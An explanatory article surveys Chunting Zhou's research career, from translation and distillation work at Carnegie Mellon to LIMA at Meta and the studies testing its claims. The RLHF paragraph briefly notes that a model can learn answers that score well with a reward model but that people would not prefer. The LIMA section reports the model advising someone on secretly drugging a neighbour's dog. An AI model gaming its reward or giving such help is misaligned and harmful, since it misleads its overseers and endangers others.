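# Chunting Zhou: from a Carnegie Mellon PhD to research scientist at Meta FAIR

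## Who is Chunting Zhou, and where has Zhou worked?

Chunting Zhou is a machine-learning researcher who works on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and on models that combine text with images. Zhou earned a PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2022 and then became a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. Zhou's two best-known papers were written at Meta. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a language model gains nearly all its knowledge in its first and largest round of training, and that the later training that makes it an assistant mostly shapes the style and format of its answers. In *Transfusion* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained one network to generate both text and images.

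### Early papers and the doctorate

Zhou's first three papers on language and classification came out in 2015, all with Francis C. M. Lau, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, as last author. Zhou's website lists one on giving an item several labels at once, one on adding category information to word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network), and one on C-LSTM, a network for classifying text. C-LSTM combined two designs that researchers had mostly used separately. A convolutional network slides a short window along the sentence and extracts features of each phrase, then a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads those features in order and builds a single representation of the sentence. A classifier uses that representation to decide, for example, whether a review is favourable.

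By 2017 Zhou was publishing with Graham Neubig, who supervised Zhou's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers by the pair from that year, both about generating the inflected forms of words. Most of Zhou's later doctoral work dealt with machine translation and text generation, and towards the end with efficient ways of adapting large models to new tasks. Zhou received the PhD in May 2022.

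Author order is a poor guide to who did what on Zhou's doctoral papers, because Zhou shared the lead on several of them. *Publications* lists equal contributions with Xuezhe Ma on a 2019 translation system, with Jiatao Gu on a 2020 study of translation models, and with Daniel Levy on another such study in 2021. Zhou and Junxian He jointly led a 2022 paper, and a dice roll decided whose name came first.

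### Meta, and the end of the Meta post

Zhou worked with Luke Zettlemoyer, whose affiliation on *Transfusion* is Meta, before joining the company. Both were co-authors on a November 2020 paper about detecting invented content in generated text. After the degree, Zhou moved to FAIR in Seattle, probably in 2022. Zhou's profile on the code-publishing site GitHub features the code for Mega, a network design that Zhou and Ma released in September 2022. The code is in Meta's research account, which is consistent with Zhou starting that summer but doesn't prove it, since Zettlemoyer was also an author and could have brought the code there.

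Zhou published often at Meta, and dblp lists seven new papers from 2023 alone, including LIMA. Zhou also served as an area chair, overseeing the reviewers for a group of submissions, at EMNLP in 2022 and at ACL, NeurIPS and EMNLP in 2023, and co-edited the proceedings of a December 2022 workshop on transfer learning for language. By 2024 Zhou was the last author on some papers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to whoever supervised the project. Megalodon, a successor to Mega from April 2024, lists Ma first and Zhou last.

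Zhou had very probably left Meta by January 2025. *Transfusion*, from August 2024, lists Zhou at Meta and marks two co-authors who had left, Arun Babu and Omer Levy, with the footnote "Work done while at Meta". In January 2025 the same footnote appeared next to Zhou's name in *CAT* (Shen, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way of compressing simple images more heavily than complicated ones. Zhou, joint senior author with Lili Yu, is the only one of the paper's seven authors listed without an institution.

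*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the month before about a model that reads raw bytes, is weaker evidence of the same thing. It marks Zhou's contribution as work done at Meta, but Margaret Li of the University of Washington and Ari Holtzman of the University of Chicago have the same mark, so it may record only where the work took place.

The last paper that clearly places Zhou at Meta is from August 2024. A copy of Zhou's Google Scholar profile from June 2026 shows no affiliation. LLMpeople's *Chunting Zhou*, an automated profile with a review date of March 2026, still lists Zhou as a research scientist at Meta AI, but it deserves little weight. It gives no dates for the job, and it links to a website and a code account under the name "chuntingzhou", whereas the code for Zhou's papers is in an account called "violet-zct".

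The dblp database also lists two papers on charging wireless sensor networks, from 2013 and 2015, under the name Chunting Zhou. Neither is on Zhou's own list, which does include the other work from 2015. They may be by someone else with the same name, or they may be early papers that Zhou chose to leave out.

### The main collaborators

Five people recur in accounts of Zhou's research. The counts below are minimums that combine dblp's list, which runs to May 2024, with the three later papers on images and bytes. Each paper counts once, from the year it first appeared.

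| Collaborator | Role | Papers shared with Zhou | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Neubig | Doctoral adviser at Carnegie Mellon | At least 18, including most of the doctoral papers and Mega | 2017–2024 |
| Xuezhe Ma | Frequent co-author, later at the University of Southern California | At least 13, including FlowSeq, Mega, LIMA, Megalodon and *Transfusion* | 2019–2024 |
| Luke Zettlemoyer | Senior researcher at Meta | At least 12, including Mega, LIMA, Megalodon, *Transfusion* and *CAT* | 2020–2025 |
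| Omer Levy | Last author of LIMA and *Transfusion*; worked on both at Meta | At least 4, including Megalodon | 2023–2024 |
| Jiatao Gu | Joint lead author on machine translation | At least 2, on knowledge distillation and on invented content in generated text | 2019–2020 |

Ma is the collaborator common to both halves of Zhou's career. They began working together on four papers in 2019, while Zhou was a doctoral student, and were still collaborating five years later on *Transfusion*. Together they produced a series of network designs for long inputs, which has since continued without Zhou. In January 2026, *Gecko* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to Megalodon. Ma worked on it from the University of Southern California and Zettlemoyer from Meta.

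### Language models and how people train them

Nearly all of this work concerns language models in some form. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and the standard way of doing so is to break the text into pieces, called tokens, and predict each from those before it. For a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, Zhou and colleagues write the probability of the whole as a product:

$$P(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

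$y_{<i}$ means all the tokens before the $i$-th, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the input before repeating the process. This is usually called autoregressive generation.

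A token is typically a word or part of a word. Before training begins, a separate program builds a fixed vocabulary of common character sequences, and every text then becomes a string of entries from that list. The size of the vocabulary is a compromise. Longer tokens mean fewer steps per page, but a bigger vocabulary needs a bigger table of embeddings. Pagnoni and colleagues give the figures for two generations of Meta's Llama models: the average token grew from 3.7 bytes in Llama 2 to 4.4 in Llama 3, at the price of an embedding table four times as large. (A byte holds one letter of plain English.)

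A standard model spends the same amount of computation on every token, even though some are much harder to predict than others. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M", few continuations are plausible and the rest of "Mozart" is easy.

The predicting network is nearly always a Transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position use information from others. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can draw on, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention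 lets information about "trophy" reach "it". Further layers process each position separately, and in large models these account for most of the computation.

Two features of attention matter for Zhou's later designs. A language model applies a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones; without it, the model could copy the token it was meant to predict. Attention also compares positions with each other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Ma and colleagues give two reasons why Transformers handle long inputs poorly. The computation grows quadratically with length, and the models perform poorly on texts longer than those they were trained on.

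Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. The loss, which measures error, is the average of $-\log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ over all tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. In a comparison that used 2 trillion tokens, Ma and colleagues report a training loss of 1.75 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1.67 for the 13-billion-parameter version. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 17 per cent and 19 per cent respectively, as a geometric average. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. A loss of 1.75 is a perplexity of about 5.8, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among six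 equally likely tokens.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on a smaller set of chosen examples. To make an assistant, developers use examples that pair a request with a good reply. The loss can stay the same as in pretraining, with only the data changed.

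Developers often call this conversion alignment, and LIMA also uses the word to mean training a pretrained model to respond to users in the desired way. In writing on AI safety, alignment usually means the broader and harder problem of making AI systems act as people intend, including in situations their training did not cover. A result about alignment in LIMA's sense does not necessarily apply to that broader problem.

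Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common next step after fine-tuning on example replies. Usually, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores, normally with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. But the method needs a steady supply of human comparisons, and the reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, so the language model can learn to give answers that score well but that those people would not prefer. LIMA used fine-tuning alone, without RLHF.

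## What did Zhou's doctoral research find?

Zhou's doctoral work first dealt with scarce data, then with making translation faster and more reliable. Its most interesting result explains why a model that produces all the words of a translation at once learns better from another model's translations than from human ones.

### Learning from little data

Zhou and Neubig's *Multi-space Variational Encoder-Decoders for Semi-supervised Labeled Sequence Transduction* (2017) deals with inflection, where a model takes a word and a set of grammatical labels, such as "past tense", and produces the right form. Their network represents the word with continuous variables and the labels with discrete ones. It can infer missing labels, so it can also learn from unannotated words, which is useful because most languages have few annotated examples. On SIGMORPHON, a standard inflection benchmark, it beat the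 best earlier single models in most languages.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding*, tried to translate single words without a bilingual dictionary. The embeddings of a language form a cloud of points, and earlier unsupervised methods looked for a linear map that would lay one language's points over another's. Zhou and colleagues replaced each point with a small Gaussian bump, so that each language became a continuous density. They then looked for the matrix $W$ that sends samples from one language to dense regions of the other, by maximising

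$$\log p(x; W) = \log p(Wx) + \log |\det W|$$

The first term rewards placing words where the other language has many words. The second penalises shrinking the space. Without this penalty, the map could squeeze all the words into one crowded spot.

The method started from a list of words spelled identically in both languages. Its advantage over other methods was largest for distant languages. From English to Japanese, it ranked the correct translation first for 52.0 per cent of test words, against 48.5 per cent for the strongest rival that started from the same list. From English to Spanish, it tied with the best earlier unsupervised method at 82.8 per cent. Without the list, its accuracy was 0.1 per cent or lower in all four directions that Zhou and colleagues tested.

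### Translating every word at once

An ordinary translation model writes one token at a time, so long sentences take longer. A non-autoregressive model predicts all the tokens in parallel. The simplest version treats them as independent of each other once the source sentence $x$ is known:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x)$$

The trouble is that most sentences have several good translations. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), of which Jiatao Gu was first author, gives the example of "Thank you", which can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. Suppose that each appears in half of the training examples. A parallel model learns that the first word is "Danke" or "Vielen" with equal probability, and that the second is "schön" or "Dank" with equal probability. If it then samples each word separately, half of its translations are wrong:

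| Output | One word at a time | All words at once |
|---|---|---|
| Danke schön | 50% | 25% |
| Vielen Dank | 50% | 25% |
| Danke Dank | 0% | 25% |
| Vielen schön | 0% | 25% |

More training doesn't help. The model already has the right probabilities for each position, but no way to coordinate them.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *FlowSeq*, added that coordination through a latent variable $z$, a set of random numbers that the model draws before it predicts any tokens:

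$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

The tokens are still independent of each other, but only once $z$ is known. If $z$ settles on "Vielen Dank", both positions follow it.

All the dependence between words now has to pass through $z$, so its distribution must be very flexible. FlowSeq builds this distribution with a generative flow, which passes Gaussian noise through a long chain of transformations that also take the source sentence into account. The transformations are invertible, so the probability of any $z$ can be calculated. During training, a separate network reads the correct translation and proposes a $z$ for it. The flow learns to make such values likely, and the decoder learns to recover the translation from them. Because $z$ has one vector per output token, each vector could simply store its own token. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues hid random tokens from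 the proposing network so that it had to use the context.

They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human references. On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller FlowSeq scored 18.55 when trained on human translations, compared with 11.80 for the best earlier model that worked in a single pass. The larger version scored 20.85, or 23.72 when trained on another model's translations. It reached 25.31 when an ordinary Transformer chose the best of 30 candidates, still below the 27.16 that the Transformer scored by itself. Using a Transformer to choose slows translation less than one might expect, because it can score all the words of a finished sentence in parallel.

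FlowSeq's decoding time stayed almost constant as sentences grew longer, while the Transformer's rose in proportion to length. But in the comparison that Zhou published with Gu two months later, a single FlowSeq pass took about 13 times as long as a pass through the simplest parallel model.

### Why simpler training data helps weaker models

By 2019 almost every parallel translation system relied on knowledge distillation. Researchers trained an ordinary autoregressive model, the teacher, and used it to translate the whole training set. They then trained the parallel model, the student, on the teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The usual explanation for why this helped was that a teacher translates a phrase like "Thank you" the same way every time, which removes alternative translations from the training data. Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) tested that explanation in *Understanding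 Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*.

Zhou and colleagues began with an exaggerated case. They paired English sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings with their German, Spanish and French versions, and trained models on all three without indicating which language they wanted. The autoregressive model nearly always kept to one language within a sentence, while the parallel model mixed them. The parallel model mixed less when they kept just one randomly chosen language for each English sentence, and less still when they used the teacher's translations. Unlike a random choice, the teacher's choice of language probably followed patterns in the English, which a student can learn.

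To apply the idea to real data, they needed to measure how many alternatives a dataset contains. Their complexity score takes each source word $x$, looks at the target words that line up with it, and calculates the entropy $H$, or uncertainty, of that distribution. It then averages over the source vocabulary $V$:

$$C(d) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} H(y \mid x)$$

The three-language dataset scored 3.67, the version with random choices 3.30 and the distilled version 2.64.

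Low complexity isn't enough by itself, since a dataset that gave every sentence the same translation would be perfectly simple and useless. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how far the word translations in an altered dataset $d$ depart from those in the real one, $r$:

$$F(d) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \sum_{y} p_r(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_r(y \mid x)}{p_d(y \mid x)}$$

They called this faithfulness, though a lower number means more faithful data. Both scores are based only on pairs of words and don't account for word order. A separate measure showed that distilled translations also follow the order of the source sentence more closely than human translations do.

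The main experiment paired four teachers, from 16 million to 218 million parameters, with six kinds of student on English-to-German translation. Larger teachers translated better, and their data was more faithful but more complex. The best teacher depended on the student. The simplest parallel model did best with data from a 37-million-parameter teacher, while the strongest, the Levenshtein Transformer, did best with data from the largest teacher. FlowSeq improved to 22 BLEU when Zhou and colleagues replaced its usual teacher with a smaller, less accurate one.

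How the teacher picked its translations mattered even more. With the same teacher, the simplest student scored 19.5 BLEU when the teacher searched for its most probable translation and 6.6 when it sampled translations at random. The same student scored 11.4 when trained on human translations, so machine-made text doesn't help in itself. But the sampled translations were both more complex and less faithful, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

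Repeated distillation gives cleaner evidence that a weak model can gain more from simpler data than it loses from the data's lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a new teacher on the previous teacher's output and repeated this for several rounds. The teachers' own scores hardly changed, but their data became simpler and less faithful. By the sixth round, the simplest student had gained 2 BLEU.

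In the "Thank you" example, if every training example translates it as "Vielen Dank", a student that predicts each word separately will always be right. It never learns "Danke schön", but it stops producing "Danke Dank". A stronger student can coordinate its words to some extent, so it gains less from simplified data and loses more. Zhou and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial sequences whose true distribution they knew. They trained a classifier that labels each position independently, and in more than 97 per cent of runs it did best on test data when trained on the most probable labels instead of real samples.

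The study also improved the best systems. When Zhou and colleagues chose whichever of the teacher's top three candidates was closest to the human translation, the Levenshtein Transformer reached 27.32 BLEU, slightly above the 27.1 of an autoregressive Transformer of similar size. However, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* that distillation also passes the teacher's errors to the student. They proposed distilling only selected examples.

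Research on parallel text generation has since moved largely to diffusion language models, which typically start with a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) lists large systems of this kind, including LLaDA and Dream. *TRAC* (2026), on translation with diffusion models, still counts multiple valid targets among the challenges of parallel translation, along with predicting the output's length. *Efficient One-to-Many Translation with Joint Multi-Stream Diffusion* (2026) takes something close to Zhou's three-language test as its goal, training one model to write translations in several languages in parallel, with a separate stream for each.

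### Detecting invented content

A fluent translation can contain content that isn't in the source. Researchers call this hallucination, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't spot it. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) set out to mark every invented word in a translation or summary.

Nobody had a large set of texts with such labels, so Zhou and colleagues made one. They took a correct translation, say "The patent covers a steel valve", and removed some of its words. BART, a pretrained model that restores damaged text, filled the gaps without access to the source sentence. It might write "The patent covers a new valve", which is fluent but unsupported. A program then found the smallest set of edits that turns one version into the other and labelled the changed words as hallucinated. Zhou and colleagues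 fine-tuned a pretrained language model to predict these labels. The labels contain errors, since BART sometimes inserts a harmless synonym, but they can be generated automatically.

For the detector's test set, three bilingual annotators marked invented words in Chinese-to-English translations of 250 sentences about patents and COVID-19. Zhou and colleagues scored the detector with F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were invented with the share of invented words that the detector flagged. A perfect score is 100.

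| Source of the text | Detector | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Translations by a standard Transformer | 65.8 | 29.5 |
| Translations by mBART, a pretrained model | 41.9 | 9.9 |
| Summaries by four systems | 55.5–65.9 | 55.1–63.7 |

The method far outperformed the baselines on translations, where they performed very poorly. On summaries, it barely beat a program that checks whether each word, or a synonym, appears in the article. Even on translations, it often missed invented words or flagged words that weren't invented, though the annotators agreed only moderately about individual words. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and true shares of invented words, but this is based on six systems and is largely due to the gap between translations and summaries. For summaries, the method overestimated the share by 5 to 11 percentage points.

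The detector's labels improved training. In self-training, a translation model learns from its own output, including its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues skipped the words that the detector flagged and kept the rest of each sentence. On Chinese patents, with only 870 patent examples, ordinary self-training scored 19.3 BLEU and the filtered version scored 20.3, or 21.0 with noise added to the input. Without the added noise, filtering reduced the share of flagged words in the output from 10.0 to 6.4 per cent, although the same detector did both the filtering and the counting.

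Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) later took a different approach in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They looked inside the translation model at how much each token contributed to its output. Their small detector outperformed strong classifiers built on large pretrained models.

### Balancing many languages in one model

A single model can translate many languages, but standard training minimises the average loss over all sentence pairs, so the languages with the most data dominate. The usual remedy is to sample languages with less data more often, but the fixed rule for doing this is based on the amount of data and doesn't account for how hard each language is to learn.

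Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, minimised a worst case instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q:\; \chi^2(q,p) \le \rho} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, L(\theta; D_i), \qquad \chi^2(q,p) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \left( \frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1 \right)^2$$

$L(\theta; D_i)$ is the model's loss on language pair $i$, $p_i$ is that pair's share of the data, and $q_i$ is the weight it receives. The inner maximum selects the weights that give the current model the highest weighted loss. The limit $\rho$ sets how far these weights can differ from the actual shares. When $\rho$ is zero, this is ordinary training, and with no limit only the language pair with the highest loss counts.

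The limit matters because judging models only by their worst language pair can favour the wrong one. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has 1.0 on all three. Looking only at the worst pair favours the second model, even though its average loss is far higher. With equal shares and $\rho = 0.1$, the objective is 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so it favours the first.

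Zhou and colleagues alternated between calculating the worst-case weights from recent losses and training normally for one pass on data resampled to match those weights. They also subtracted an ordinary model's loss on each language from the new model's loss, so that a language didn't gain weight merely for being hard. The weights still changed in ways that no rule based on data size would produce. On one set of TED talks, Korean kept a raised weight despite its plentiful data, while Hindi's weight fell once the model had learned it, even though Hindi had little data.

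The gains were consistent but small. For German, French, Tamil and Turkish, average BLEU rose from 24.76 with the best fixed rule to 25.06 when translating into English, and from 20.29 to 20.72 when translating from English. On TED talks in eight related languages, BLEU for translation from English rose from 21.46 to 22.21. Earlier worst-case methods scored below the best fixed rule. The smallest language didn't always benefit. In translation from English, Turkish, with 4 per cent of the data, scored 15.53 under the new method and 16.44 under almost equal sampling. But German scored 1.4 BLEU lower under almost equal sampling than under the new method.

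### Adapting large models with few parameters

Fine-tuning normally changes every parameter, so each new task needs its own full copy of the model. By 2021 there were several ways to freeze the original parameters and train a small addition. Adapters insert small networks between the layers. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the keys and values that attention draws on. LoRA adds a trainable update, the product of two thin matrices, to existing matrices. Zhou was joint lead author of *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which showed that all three methods do nearly the same thing. Each adds a learned change to a hidden state, the vector $h$ that a part of the network produces from its input $x$.

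| Method | New value of $h$ |
|---|---|
| Adapter | $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(h W_{\text{down}})\, W_{\text{up}}$ |
| Prefix tuning | $(1-\lambda)\, h + \lambda\, \mathrm{softmax}(x W_q P_k^\top)\, P_v$ |
| LoRA | $h + s\, x W_{\text{down}} W_{\text{up}}$ |

In adapters and LoRA, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses a vector to a few numbers and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it again, which saves parameters. With vectors of length 1,024 and a bottleneck of 30, the two matrices have 61,440 parameters, while a full matrix has over a million.

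Prefix tuning has a similar form, though it looks different, because attention is a weighted average. If the added vectors $P_k$ and $P_v$ receive a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the result is $1-\lambda$ times the original output plus $\lambda$ times an average over the added vectors. That second term also compresses and then expands the input, with the number of prefix vectors as the bottleneck.

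Putting the methods in a common form let He and colleagues swap their parts and see which ones mattered. Changes computed from a layer's input worked better than changes computed from its output. Adding many new parameters helped more in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, than in attention. With only 0.1 per cent of the parameters to train, attention was the better place to add them. Prefix tuning, which modifies attention, scored 35.2 BLEU on English-to-Romanian translation, compared with 33.0 for an adapter on the feed-forward layers.

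Their combined method, the MAM Adapter, puts a small prefix in the attention layers and a larger, scaled adapter beside the feed-forward layers. It trained 6.7 per cent of the parameters and matched full fine-tuning on both generation tasks. On Romanian translation, it scored 37.5 BLEU, against 37.3 for full fine-tuning. On news summaries, it scored 21.90 against 21.94 by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. Published scores for full fine-tuning were slightly higher, at 37.7 and 22.27, but He and colleagues couldn't reproduce them.

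On two classification tasks, the MAM Adapter trained 0.5 per cent of the parameters and came within half a percentage point of full fine-tuning. LoRA and ordinary adapters did almost as well on these tasks, so the combination mainly helps with generating text. It saves storage, but training took between 1 and 1.5 times as long as full fine-tuning.

In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) then trained T0, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to give the same answer to differently worded prompts for the same task. They trained it on unlabelled examples, using LoRA in the feed-forward layers. This raised its accuracy on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points.

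## What did LIMA claim about alignment, and how has the claim fared?

LIMA argued that turning a pretrained language model into an assistant is mostly a matter of style, and that a thousand good examples can be enough. Later studies largely support the claim about style. They also found that further training can make models much better at tasks such as mathematics, which LIMA's experiments barely tested.

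### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes many kinds of writing, from encyclopaedia articles to forum arguments. If the hypothesis is right, a pretrained model can already write like a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning only has to select that way of writing.

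Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if the hypothesis were true, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well. They tested this prediction, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis itself. LIMA can be read weakly, as claiming only that a model can learn an assistant's style from a few examples, or strongly, as claiming that training after pretraining adds no ability. If a model learned the style from a thousand examples but still got better at algebra over the next hundred thousand, the weak reading would be true and the strong one false.

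### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained language model, and collected exactly 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers:

| Source | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | Highly rated questions and answers |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | The same, on subjects such as cooking and travel |
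| wikiHow | 200 | How-to articles |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | Stories and poems |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | Language tasks such as summarising |
| The authors themselves | 200 | Varied requests, answered in a uniform tone |

For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They usually began the answers they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question.

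The whole training set totaled about 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained the model with the ordinary next-token loss, without RLHF or answers copied from another chatbot. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out text got worse while its answers got better, so they chose the final version by hand, using 50 extra prompts.

### How LIMA compared with other assistants

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts:

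| Other model | LIMA better | Tie | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Alpaca 65B is the most informative comparison, because Zhou and colleagues built it from the same LLaMA model with 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA beat it with about a fiftieth as many. According to the paper's abstract, LIMA's answers were as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, but more than half of those were ties. LIMA won 24 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

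Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half excellent and failing six. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 45 per cent of the answers were excellent and 20 per cent failed.

The results on unsafe requests were weaker. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle them, and LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but recommended a drug to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA's data made it less safe. Its harm score on dangerous requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's chat version scored 1.00.

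### What mattered in the data

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, filtered Stack Exchange data scored 3.83 and unfiltered data 3.33, which suggests that quality matters. Data from wikiHow, which has good answers but only "how to" prompts, scored 3.49. They took the gap between this and the filtered Stack Exchange score as evidence that more diverse prompts help, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the score.

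That last result is less surprising given how ChatGPT graded the answers. Its instructions reserved the top grade for answers that were easy to read because of headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and the next grade for useful answers that were poorly organised. A model that gained knowledge but kept the same layout might not have scored higher.

A few examples of the right kind greatly improved LIMA's responses. Its training data had no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test chats it stopped following instructions within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model from scratch. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Six examples with detailed formatting requirements also enabled LIMA to write a marketing plan with all the sections a user had asked for, though none of the six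 was a marketing plan.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that good examples take a lot of effort to write and that an unlucky sample or hostile prompt can easily produce a weak answer. The people who wrote the test prompts had also been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

A larger gap in the design is that Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to the same LLaMA model, so they couldn't measure what it would have added. DaVinci003 was trained with RLHF, but it had a different base model. The main test measured which answers people preferred, mostly without checking whether they were correct. In *LIMA*, a talk posted in July 2023, Zhou said the model was weak at coding and mathematics because its base model had seen too little of either in pretraining and the fine-tuning data lacked good examples.

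### Evidence that alignment changes little

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect of alignment token by token. They had Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position they gave the pretrained Llama 2 the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent. The tokens that differed most were largely matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

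Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour with no training at all. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three model answers in front of each request, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5:

| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

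This is good evidence that an assistant's style is easy to obtain. But Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and found that it matched the official tuned versions only for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. URIAL did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because its three examples are all single exchanges.

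The token comparison is weaker evidence about ability. The pretrained model always continued text that the chat model had written, so it never had to produce a good answer on its own. A small share of tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues found that models using URIAL were still weak at coding and mathematics, and accept that tuning may be necessary for tasks such as coding.

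### Evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced human preference with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

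$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, with no sign of levelling off after a thousand examples.

They also compared training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data with training it on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model trained on LIMA's data got 14.7 per cent right and the one trained on maths got 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24 per cent of the time. This seriously weakens LIMA's evidence, at least on questions with a right answer, because a judge that rewards style will make it look as if learning style is enough.

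Raghavendra and colleagues' error analysis supports the weak reading and counts against the strong one. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then hardly changed, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. A defender of LIMA could reply that the model already had the reasoning skill and was learning to apply it, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

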